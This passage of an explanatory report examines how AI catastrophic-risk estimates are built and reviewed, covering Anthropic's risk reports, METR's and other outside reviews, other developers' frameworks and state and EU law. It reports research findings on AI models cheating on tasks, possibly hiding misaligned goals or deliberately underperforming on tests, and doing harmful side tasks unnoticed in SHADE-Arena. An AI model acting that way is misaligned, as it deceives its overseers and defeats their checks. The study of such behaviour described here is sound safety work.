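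The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project put Carlsmith's chain of premises online in 2023 as an interactive model. Users can move a slider for each premise, compare their results with those of the experts who reviewed his report, and decide how much weight to give each reviewer. They can also give weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom.

One control adds uncertainty to all six premises at once. With Carlsmith's values as the starting point, adding uncertainty lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean. The project's modelers explained that the fall in risk is an illusion, for the same reason as in the four-step example.

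However, the model treats uncertainty about the six premises as independent and has no setting for linking them. Users can therefore test any value for a premise, but they can't test the independence assumption, which Soares disputed. At a workshop, some people who examined the model suggested splitting the third premise in two. Some also doubted that trillion-dollar damage was a natural stage on the way to a takeover, since a takeover might happen quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. An interactive model makes such gaps easier to find, but users can't fill them without rebuilding it.

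### Sensitivity auditing

The methods described so far don't test whether the modelers chose the right question. In 2013 Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who helped develop variance-based methods, and several colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. An auditor asks the usual technical questions and also examines who built the model, for whom, and what they left out.

Under their rules, the auditor looks for assumptions that the authors never stated and for elaborate mathematics that serves mainly to impress. The auditor also checks whether the authors understated their uncertainty to get a firm answer or exaggerated it to avoid one. A company that opposes a safety rule has a reason to exaggerate uncertainty, because a very wide range can make any action look premature. Finally, the auditor asks whether the authors answered the right question and whether people affected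 by the decision would have framed it differently.

Carlsmith told readers that he and the people he discussed AI risk with were heavily selected for concern about it. Froolow's respondents came from forums with a similar outlook, so dropping any one respondent would not reveal a bias that most of them shared. To test for that bias, Froolow would have had to survey different people.

An auditor of SaferAI's models might question the choice to count harm only in dollars. Varying the number of attackers would not show how the ranking of scenarios might change if deaths were counted too.

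Sensitivity auditing produces no sensitivity index, and two auditors may choose different assumptions to question. It can also continue indefinitely, because every model omits far more than it includes. An auditor can limit the work by focusing on omissions that could reverse the decision the estimate is meant to support.

### What a minimum analysis would contain

No single method covers values, links, structure and framing, so authors who want readers to be able to judge a risk estimate should publish at least the following:

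- the distribution they used for each input, and whether they drew the inputs independently
- the mean, the median and the full spread of the result
- a measure of each input's importance that allows for interactions, such as the total Sobol index, with the scale they used
- the result when the steps most likely to share a cause move together
- the result from at least one other plausible structure, preferably one proposed by a critic
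- the smallest change in the assumptions that would reverse the decision
- the assumptions they never varied, with the direction in which each probably pushes the result

For the four-step example, all of this would fit on a page. Suppose a company had promised not to release a system with a mean risk above 10%. If the steps are independent, the mean is 6.25% and the company could release the system. But a one-in-seven chance that a common cause makes the steps move together would raise the mean above 10%, so the company would have to explain why it thought the chance was lower than that.

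## What do AI developers publish, and what does the law require?

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports on how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Its argument has become more explicit, but it still states its conclusions as verbal ratings such as "very low".

### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot about a single danger, which it called sabotage. Sabotage is when an AI model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting the company's safety research. The pilot focused on Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

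The argument's three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks taking more than tens of minutes, that it couldn't dependably hide what it was doing during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic then went through nine pathways to catastrophe, stating for each how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, from its goals, and from the company's ability to notice and respond.

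Test results supplied many of the inputs. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete an ordinary task while also completing a harmful one without being caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing first, it couldn't avoid mentioning the harmful task. Anthropic cautioned that better prompting might have produced a more capable saboteur, so readers know this input could understate the model's ability.

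The pilot also contained something like a sensitivity analysis. Anthropic listed four factors supporting its conclusion: the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic wrote that substantially weakening any one of them could substantially raise the risk. This doesn't show readers which factor matters most.

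Anthropic didn't publish a number because its staff didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. It could still have published each person's estimate, which would have shown what they meant by "very low".

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the report because they could help people misuse AI or would reveal commercial secrets. Many of its technical employees could read the full text, as could METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic also gave METR documents about the model's abilities and details of its training that were never in the report. Readers who have only the public version therefore can't check everything the conclusion depended on.

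The pilot was partly out of date when it appeared. Anthropic had already released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and neither met the conditions for the pilot's argument to apply.

### Ratings for the whole company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February extended the approach to all the company's models and to four dangers. Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible" and gave the same rating to the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low". For new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, its rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

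Anthropic (2026) had announced that these reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The ratings rank the risks, so a reader can tell that new kinds of weapons worried the company more than automated research, but not how much more.

The report was more specific about severity. Anthropic was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by about half or more. An increase of half would add five percentage points to a likelihood of 10%, but only one to a likelihood of 2%. Readers therefore also need an estimate of the other risks to judge how bad sabotage would be.

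Anthropic also separated marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is the danger its models add to that from other companies' models. Absolute risk, as the February report defined it, is the danger if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If five companies sold equally capable models that could help people build a weapon, withdrawing one might prevent almost no attacks. Each company could then call its marginal risk very low even though the absolute risk was high.

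Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for these reports. Under the July version, Anthropic must describe each danger, the evidence about its models and the safeguards, then explain its reasoning and give an overall assessment. It must acknowledge significant absolute risks even if its marginal contribution is small. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks. The policy doesn't require a probability, a range or a sensitivity analysis.

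### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes the company's most explicit causal model so far, which concerns misalignment, a broader term that replaced "sabotage". An AI model is misaligned, roughly, if what drives its output is something that a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it to follow. The analysis covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally.

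Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts:

Total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk arises without anyone intending it and leads to harm through one of eight listed pathways. Uncovered risk is also unintended but leads to harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system has deliberately put into a model.

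Covered risk is in turn the sum of the risks from three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behavior across a broad range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

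Risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Most of these factors get a level in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No level | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low (chance and harm combined) | Included in the previous column | Low |

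The nine factors have only seven levels because two factors share a level and the harm from pervasive misalignment has none. Anthropic treats pervasive misalignment as a worst case, so a cautious reader can assume that the factor without a level is as bad as possible.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls these formulas accounting identities. They are true by definition, because any misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or not. The formulas therefore include every kind of covered misalignment, but they can't show that the risk is low. Whether it is low depends on the levels, and each level needs its own evidence.

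### What a reader can recompute

Suppose a reader replaces the words with numbers, taking "high" to mean 90%, "somewhat low" 30%, "low" 10% and "very low" 1%. The reader also measures harm as a fraction of one full catastrophe and sets the missing factor to 100%. Known misalignment then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%. Pervasive misalignment contributes 0.3% and context-dependent misalignment 1%, so the covered risk is 2.2%.

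Another reader agrees about "high" but takes "somewhat low" to mean 10%, "low" 1% and "very low" 0.1%. For this reader the covered risk is about 0.03%, roughly 75 times lower. Both readings are consistent with the report because, according to thezvi, no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium".

The structure does allow some conclusions that don't depend on such choices. The most important one is about Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain its models.

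Six of the seven levels appear to depend at least partly on this claim. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if its models are bad at hiding it. The argument that safeguards would prevent most of the harm also depends on people noticing the misbehavior. The "high" level is the exception, because it reflects behavior people have already observed.

Each row of the table contains exactly two of these six levels, so if Claim 1 were false and all six were three times too low as a result, each row's risk and the total would be nine times too low. The first reader's estimate would rise from 2.2% to about 20%, and the second's from 0.03% to about 0.26%. A reader who saw a one-in-ten chance of such an error would need to multiply the covered risk by 1.8 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9), whatever "low" means.

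As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models perform poorly in tests of skills such as disguising their actions or reasoning without writing the reasoning down. But a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to hide them from the testers, which Anthropic lists as the first limitation of its analysis.

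Claim 1 also affects how much weight to give separate pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion. Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately produced misaligned models, how the current models were trained, and tests of those models' behavior. Anthropic concludes no more than "unlikely" from any one of these arguments alone.

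Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each of the four arguments cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of four. If the arguments are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.4%. If all four could fail for the same reason, such as the model hiding its goals well, together they may be only slightly stronger than one argument, and the probability would stay close to 20%. Anthropic's arguments probably lie somewhere between these extremes, but readers can't tell where from the wording.

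### Risks outside the eight pathways

Anthropic also judges the risk from pathways outside its list to be low, because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight. But thezvi objects that dealing with eight known dangers is weak evidence about unknown ones, because the company prepared for those eight. It would be stronger evidence if someone else had thought of eight dangers and Anthropic's existing safeguards had turned out to stop them.

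The list of pathways has changed since the pilot, which included leaks by a model that wanted to harm its developer. Anthropic said this was the pathway it was least able to rule out, but leaks aren't among the eight pathways in the February and August reports. Anthropic had described leaks as the pathway furthest removed from direct catastrophe, which may explain the omission.

The definition of the danger has also narrowed. In February, Anthropic said that sabotage could result from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August analysis excludes honest mistakes, which thezvi criticizes because an AI system can do great damage while carelessly pursuing some other goal. The two reports' ratings therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and if anything, the narrower definition should have lowered the August rating.

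On engineered risk, Anthropic argues that it would be hard to hide a capable flaw in a model and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose, such as stealing data, and cause far more harm than they intended.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In August, Anthropic nevertheless raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In a later document about its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic said it raised the rating because it had become less certain after disclosures about how AI models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

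Anthropic thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. This can be reasonable, since the mean risk rises when bad outcomes become more plausible, but readers can't see how large the adjustment was. The incidents reduced Anthropic's confidence in what it had learned from its deliberately misaligned models. Those findings are one of its arguments that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, yet the level for that factor is still "very low".

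The higher rating also has a simpler explanation, as thezvi points out. Anthropic rates engineered risk as "low", and a sum of risks can't be smaller than any of its parts. If "low" means the same thing throughout the report, the total was at least "low" before Anthropic accounted for the incidents. If it doesn't, readers can't add the parts. Either problem would have been obvious if Anthropic had used numbers.

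A grade can also stay the same when the assessed risk rises. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models".

A system card is the document that a developer issues about a model when releasing it. Two published copies of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by one word in a sentence about the risk from misalignment, which "remains" very low in one copy and "remains" low in the other. If the company had published numbers instead, for example 0.1% in one copy and 1% in the other, readers would at least have known the size of the difference.

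Facts about safeguards can also change a rating. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic downgraded one of its February safety judgments after finding that it had wrongly assumed a safeguard was running.

It is also unclear what a higher rating commits Anthropic to. Axios reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing its AI development in general. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain why the benefits justify the risks, and it could in principle write that explanation for a rating of "low", "medium" or "high".

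### Numbers for abilities, words for risks

The reports contain precise figures, mostly about what the models can do. Anthropic's policy sets two alternative thresholds for automated research. The first is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, and the second if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably relate to automation.

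The policy explains what doubling means. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the overall improvement is ninefold. At double speed, two such years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A reader who measured a 30-fold improvement in a year could calculate that progress was only about 1.5 times as fast as normal (ln 30 ÷ ln 9), which is below the threshold.

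The August report also introduces CoBench, a test in which AI models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. As thezvi reports, Mythos 5 found 50.3% of the causes and Model 2 found 62.8%. Anthropic believes a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. Readers can dispute that figure, but they can't run the test because the problems come from inside the company. Anthropic also left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so the scores understate how much of this work the models can do.

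These figures are more informative than the evidence in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's rating for automated research then depended mainly on its small staff survey. The company's older tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from another. Axios quoted a similar admission from August that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

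The step from abilities to risk is still described only in words, not numbers. A reader can see that Model 2 scores 62.8% on CoBench, but not how much the risk would rise if it scored 75%.

### Who sees the full version

Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from the public reports for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to avoid helping people cause harm. Anthropic promises to disclose each removal and try to justify it briefly. For example, the February report's table of contents includes an appendix marked only as redacted. Anthropic must give the complete text to at least 200 employees.

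The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated research and so much has been removed from the report that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Either Anthropic's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can decide whether the removals are that extensive. The trust can also request a review of any report, but it didn't do so for the August one.

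METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of that report anyway, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions.

### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their published assessments on thresholds for dangerous abilities instead of a sum of risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines "high" and "critical" levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the "high" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the "critical" level could open new ones. OpenAI says that for major releases it will publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary.

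Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. The company sets lower alert thresholds that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model.

Both frameworks describe causal pathways and rely mainly on test results. Neither requires a probability of harm or an analysis of how the conclusion would change with different assumptions. Readers learn whether a model is above or below a threshold, or that the company isn't sure. In August 2026, for example, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities. That is clear about the threshold, but "can't rule out" could mean a 2% or a 60%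 chance that the model has those abilities.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 allowed its models to answer at most one in 20 forbidden requests about dangerous subjects, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can easily dispute these numbers, and the second looks very lenient. But they limit test scores rather than risk, since a model that answers one forbidden request in 25 could be harmless or extremely dangerous, depending on what it reveals and to whom.

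Anthropic's August report therefore shows more fully than these frameworks how the parts of a risk fit together. It reaches level 3 and some of level 4 on the ladder in the first section, because it gives the structure and much of the evidence but no values that a reader could multiply.

### European rules

The law also requires developers to disclose some of this material. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can show that they comply.

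Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety agree to build risk models from scenarios and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can express the estimates in numbers or words, including a one-word rating, so Anthropic's "low" would be an acceptable format.

The code asks for much more reasoning than that. Companies must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must cover the results of the risk analysis, justify the decision that the risk is acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The last requirement resembles a sensitivity analysis, because a company has to identify the assumptions that could reverse its decision.

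The public is entitled to much less. Companies publish a summary of the report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The code therefore relies mainly on a regulator that sees the reasoning in confidence.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public statements. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require developers to provide a numerical risk estimate or their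 complete reasoning.

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe than Anthropic's reports do. The law covers certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and addresses the legal definition in separate documents. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people could fall under the law without being the kind of event whose risk Anthropic rated "low" in August.

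SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it matters legally whether a company describes a risk in words or numbers. If the company's own analysts had estimated 5% and it published 0.1%, a prosecutor could compare the two figures, but if it had published "low", the prosecutor would first have to establish what "low" meant.

Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years. After an accident, investigators could therefore examine reasoning that the public never saw.

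New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A framework explains how a company assesses risk in general, so readers could use it to check whether the company followed its own method. These duties don't require a numerical estimate of the risk from a particular model.

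Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could see reasoning that the public can't. How much the audits improve risk estimates will depend on whether auditors examine that reasoning or only check that the developer followed its published procedures.

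## What have outside reviewers found when they checked the reasoning?

Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR spent about seven weeks checking that rating. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

### A survey of 16 employees

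The danger is that an AI model takes over research and development, in AI or another field, and dramatically speeds it up. Based mainly on its survey of 16 employees, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the rating covered, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that this model and its weaker ones could not automate research in any field.

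Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people asked believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

Five of the 16 employees did not answer "no" at first. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes figures from the model's system card showing that three had said it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR wrote that the accurate result was 15 employees who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer.

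"Below 50%" was also the lowest answer on the form, so an employee who saw a 1% chance had to choose the same option as one who saw a 49% chance. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower than either figure, because an automated researcher would not necessarily cause one. If it did so one time in 100, the two employees' estimates would imply risks of 0.01% and 0.49%. But Anthropic did not estimate the chance of that later step. It argued that the ability itself was missing, and the survey could not show that this was more than somewhat likely.

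Contacting only the five created another problem, because the follow-up could correct mistaken "yes" answers but not mistaken "no" answers, even if employees made both mistakes equally often. Staff might also feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, so it treated this as a minor issue.

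The survey's wording may have biased answers in the same direction. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter accurately. In its 2025 randomized trial, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much a new model helps them, especially if they have hardly used it.

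The small sample was a lesser concern. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 employees at random and all had answered "no", up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

### Faults that better survey answers would not fix

Anthropic's argument treated full automation as the point where the danger begins, which left a gap that no survey result could close. METR objected that progress could speed up massively without full automation, since AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyze all the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

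Anthropic also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in every other field. The warning would come too late if AI models automated weapons research first. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated first, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with data comparing AI models with human experts in several fields.

A reader could have found some of these faults in Anthropic's public documents, but others were visible only in the survey form or private correspondence.

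| Fault | Where it was visible | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The case rests mainly on 16 people | Risk report | The evidence is weak |
| Five people changed or reconsidered their answers after a follow-up | System card | The result may hide disagreement |
| Partial automation is left out | Risk report | Progress could speed up before full automation |
| The early-warning claim has no argument | Risk report | Another field could come first |
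| The lowest answer is "below 50%" | Survey form | "No" could mean 1% or 49% |
| The wording leans toward "no" | Survey form | It may have discouraged high answers |
| A missing answer is counted as "no" | Correspondence | Agreement looks unanimous |
| The risk report leaves out the word "modest" | Survey form | Staff seem to have ruled out more than they did |

Readers could therefore see the gaps in the argument but not most of the faults in the measurement. Anthropic could have revealed three of the four hidden faults by publishing the survey's introduction, the question and its possible answers, none of which would obviously help a competitor or a criminal.

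### Why METR still agreed with the rating

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based only on the evidence in the original report. It changed its verdict because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated one of those fields. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which helped but was not enough.

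Months of public use are good evidence about a model's abilities, because many people have an incentive to find out whether it can do their research for them. But Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model, and it will never have it for a model it uses only internally, such as Model 2 in the August report.

On April 27, METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest". Those corrections removed one significant issue and one minor issue. Fixing the rest would have required a different survey. METR suggested offering an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage, using neutral wording, and recruiting more participants. It also suggested tracking spending on AI research, the efficiency of algorithms, and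 other measures that might give earlier warning.

### What changed in the earlier reviews

METR had already criticized the same survey in March, when it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It said the claim that "0 of 16" employees saw a replacement for an entry-level researcher was somewhat overstated, but rated this a minor issue. It also recommended stricter tests.

In the March review, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognize when Anthropic was testing it and hide misbehavior. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such tests. It also saw misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with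 five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR did not search for cheating in exactly the same way for both models.

Anthropic had published results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful task unnoticed. In a private answer, it later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. That made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

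The most striking correction came from the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One assumption concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them.

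Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders could not have found the error from the public text, and Anthropic had apparently missed it.

METR tried to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown. These checks could catch an honest mistake but would probably not have caught deliberate deception by the company.

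An early version of the October review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. In March, Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two significant and six minor issues. The counts are a rough guide to improvement, because a company can remove an issue either by supporting a claim better or by dropping it. METR also dropped or downgraded some issues because of private information that was not in the public report, so readers have to take METR's word that the information was convincing.

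### A review from outside the company

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review based almost entirely on public documents. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months. Most of the paper's authors belong to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and one is from SaferAI. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

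The safety case concerned "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm in this way:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
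3. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The reviewers' most important objection was to the first step. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from doing severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do such harm. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found little more than a short paragraph comparing AI models to human staff.

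They also offered two counterexamples in which ordinary controls failed without anyone evading them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

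The CrowdStrike case is the better example. The reviewers defined severe harm as a loss of over $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold. Both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about deliberate harm. But if a careless change can get through a company's checks, a deliberate one that looks careless might too, and its author might not need exceptional stealth.

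DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the team had to supply its own definition. It was also unclear what DeepMind meant when it said its case covered "internal deployment". This could mean deployment to a few research teams or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The same model could do far more damage if deployed across all of Google.

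Barrett and colleagues were less critical of the second step. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. For example, DeepMind had not ruled out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard they would expect for a decision to deploy a dangerous system. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or had written it only as research. If it was only research, some of their complaints, such as the one about missing engineering documents, are too harsh.

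DeepMind's outside reviewers also could not tell whether the company had never analyzed certain hazards or had not published the analysis. METR could ask Anthropic such questions and usually got an answer. DeepMind's reviewers still found a serious weakness in the central argument without any confidential material, because DeepMind had set out the steps unusually clearly.

| Review | Access | Time | Main finding | What the developer changed |
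|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Full report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | About 10 weeks | Sabotage risk is very low, but parts of the argument may be overconfident | Revised its account of training and other passages |
| METR, March 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | About 3 weeks | Sabotage risk is very low, but evidence about hidden goals and abilities is weak | Made revisions that removed eight issues |
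| METR, May 2026 | Private supplement, survey questions, correspondence | About 7 weeks | Risk is very low, but the report does not establish it | METR expected two corrections to the account of the survey |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2026 | Public documents, brief contact with DeepMind | 3 months, part-time | The safety case has important gaps | No revision during the review |

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating all three times, which supports the ratings. But each time METR relied partly on experience with earlier models or on the model's record since release, so its reviews are weaker evidence that Anthropic's reasoning alone would lead to the right rating for a new kind of model.

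### Who could stop publication

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked each review before publication. In October 2025, METR understood informally that the check was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. For the March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR said this was because the two organizations were still piloting the process.

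Anthropic didn't use the veto. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the company had trained Opus 4.6, and in May there were no redactions. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

Even an unused veto can matter, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid it. The May review was blunt, which suggests that METR didn't soften it much. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, were free to criticize DeepMind but had no right to see anything.

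### The August report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report.

The first review, on misalignment, was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report. METR made small changes after receiving the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

By the time that review came out, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not make all the relevant information public, so outside evaluators would examine it and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It added that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

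METR had this deeper access for the second review, in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. This disagreement matters because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

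The public can't examine much of the basis for METR's assessment. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

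Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it, so another expert might have read it differently from METR. METR knew far more about Anthropic in November than in May, but readers had to rely more on its judgment. In May, they could follow METR's objections to the survey one by one and decide whether they agreed.

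### When the outsider builds the assessment

A reviewer who starts from a company's argument may overlook dangers that the company left out. In early 2026, METR instead wrote its own assessment of whether AI agents used inside AI companies might deliberately cause harm there. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR tested the four companies' internal models, examined private evidence and gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which of this evidence METR made public, but METR says they had no editorial control. This arrangement let METR choose which dangers to consider and ask about them at all four companies, though it still depended on the companies for much of the evidence.

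### A critic with only the published model

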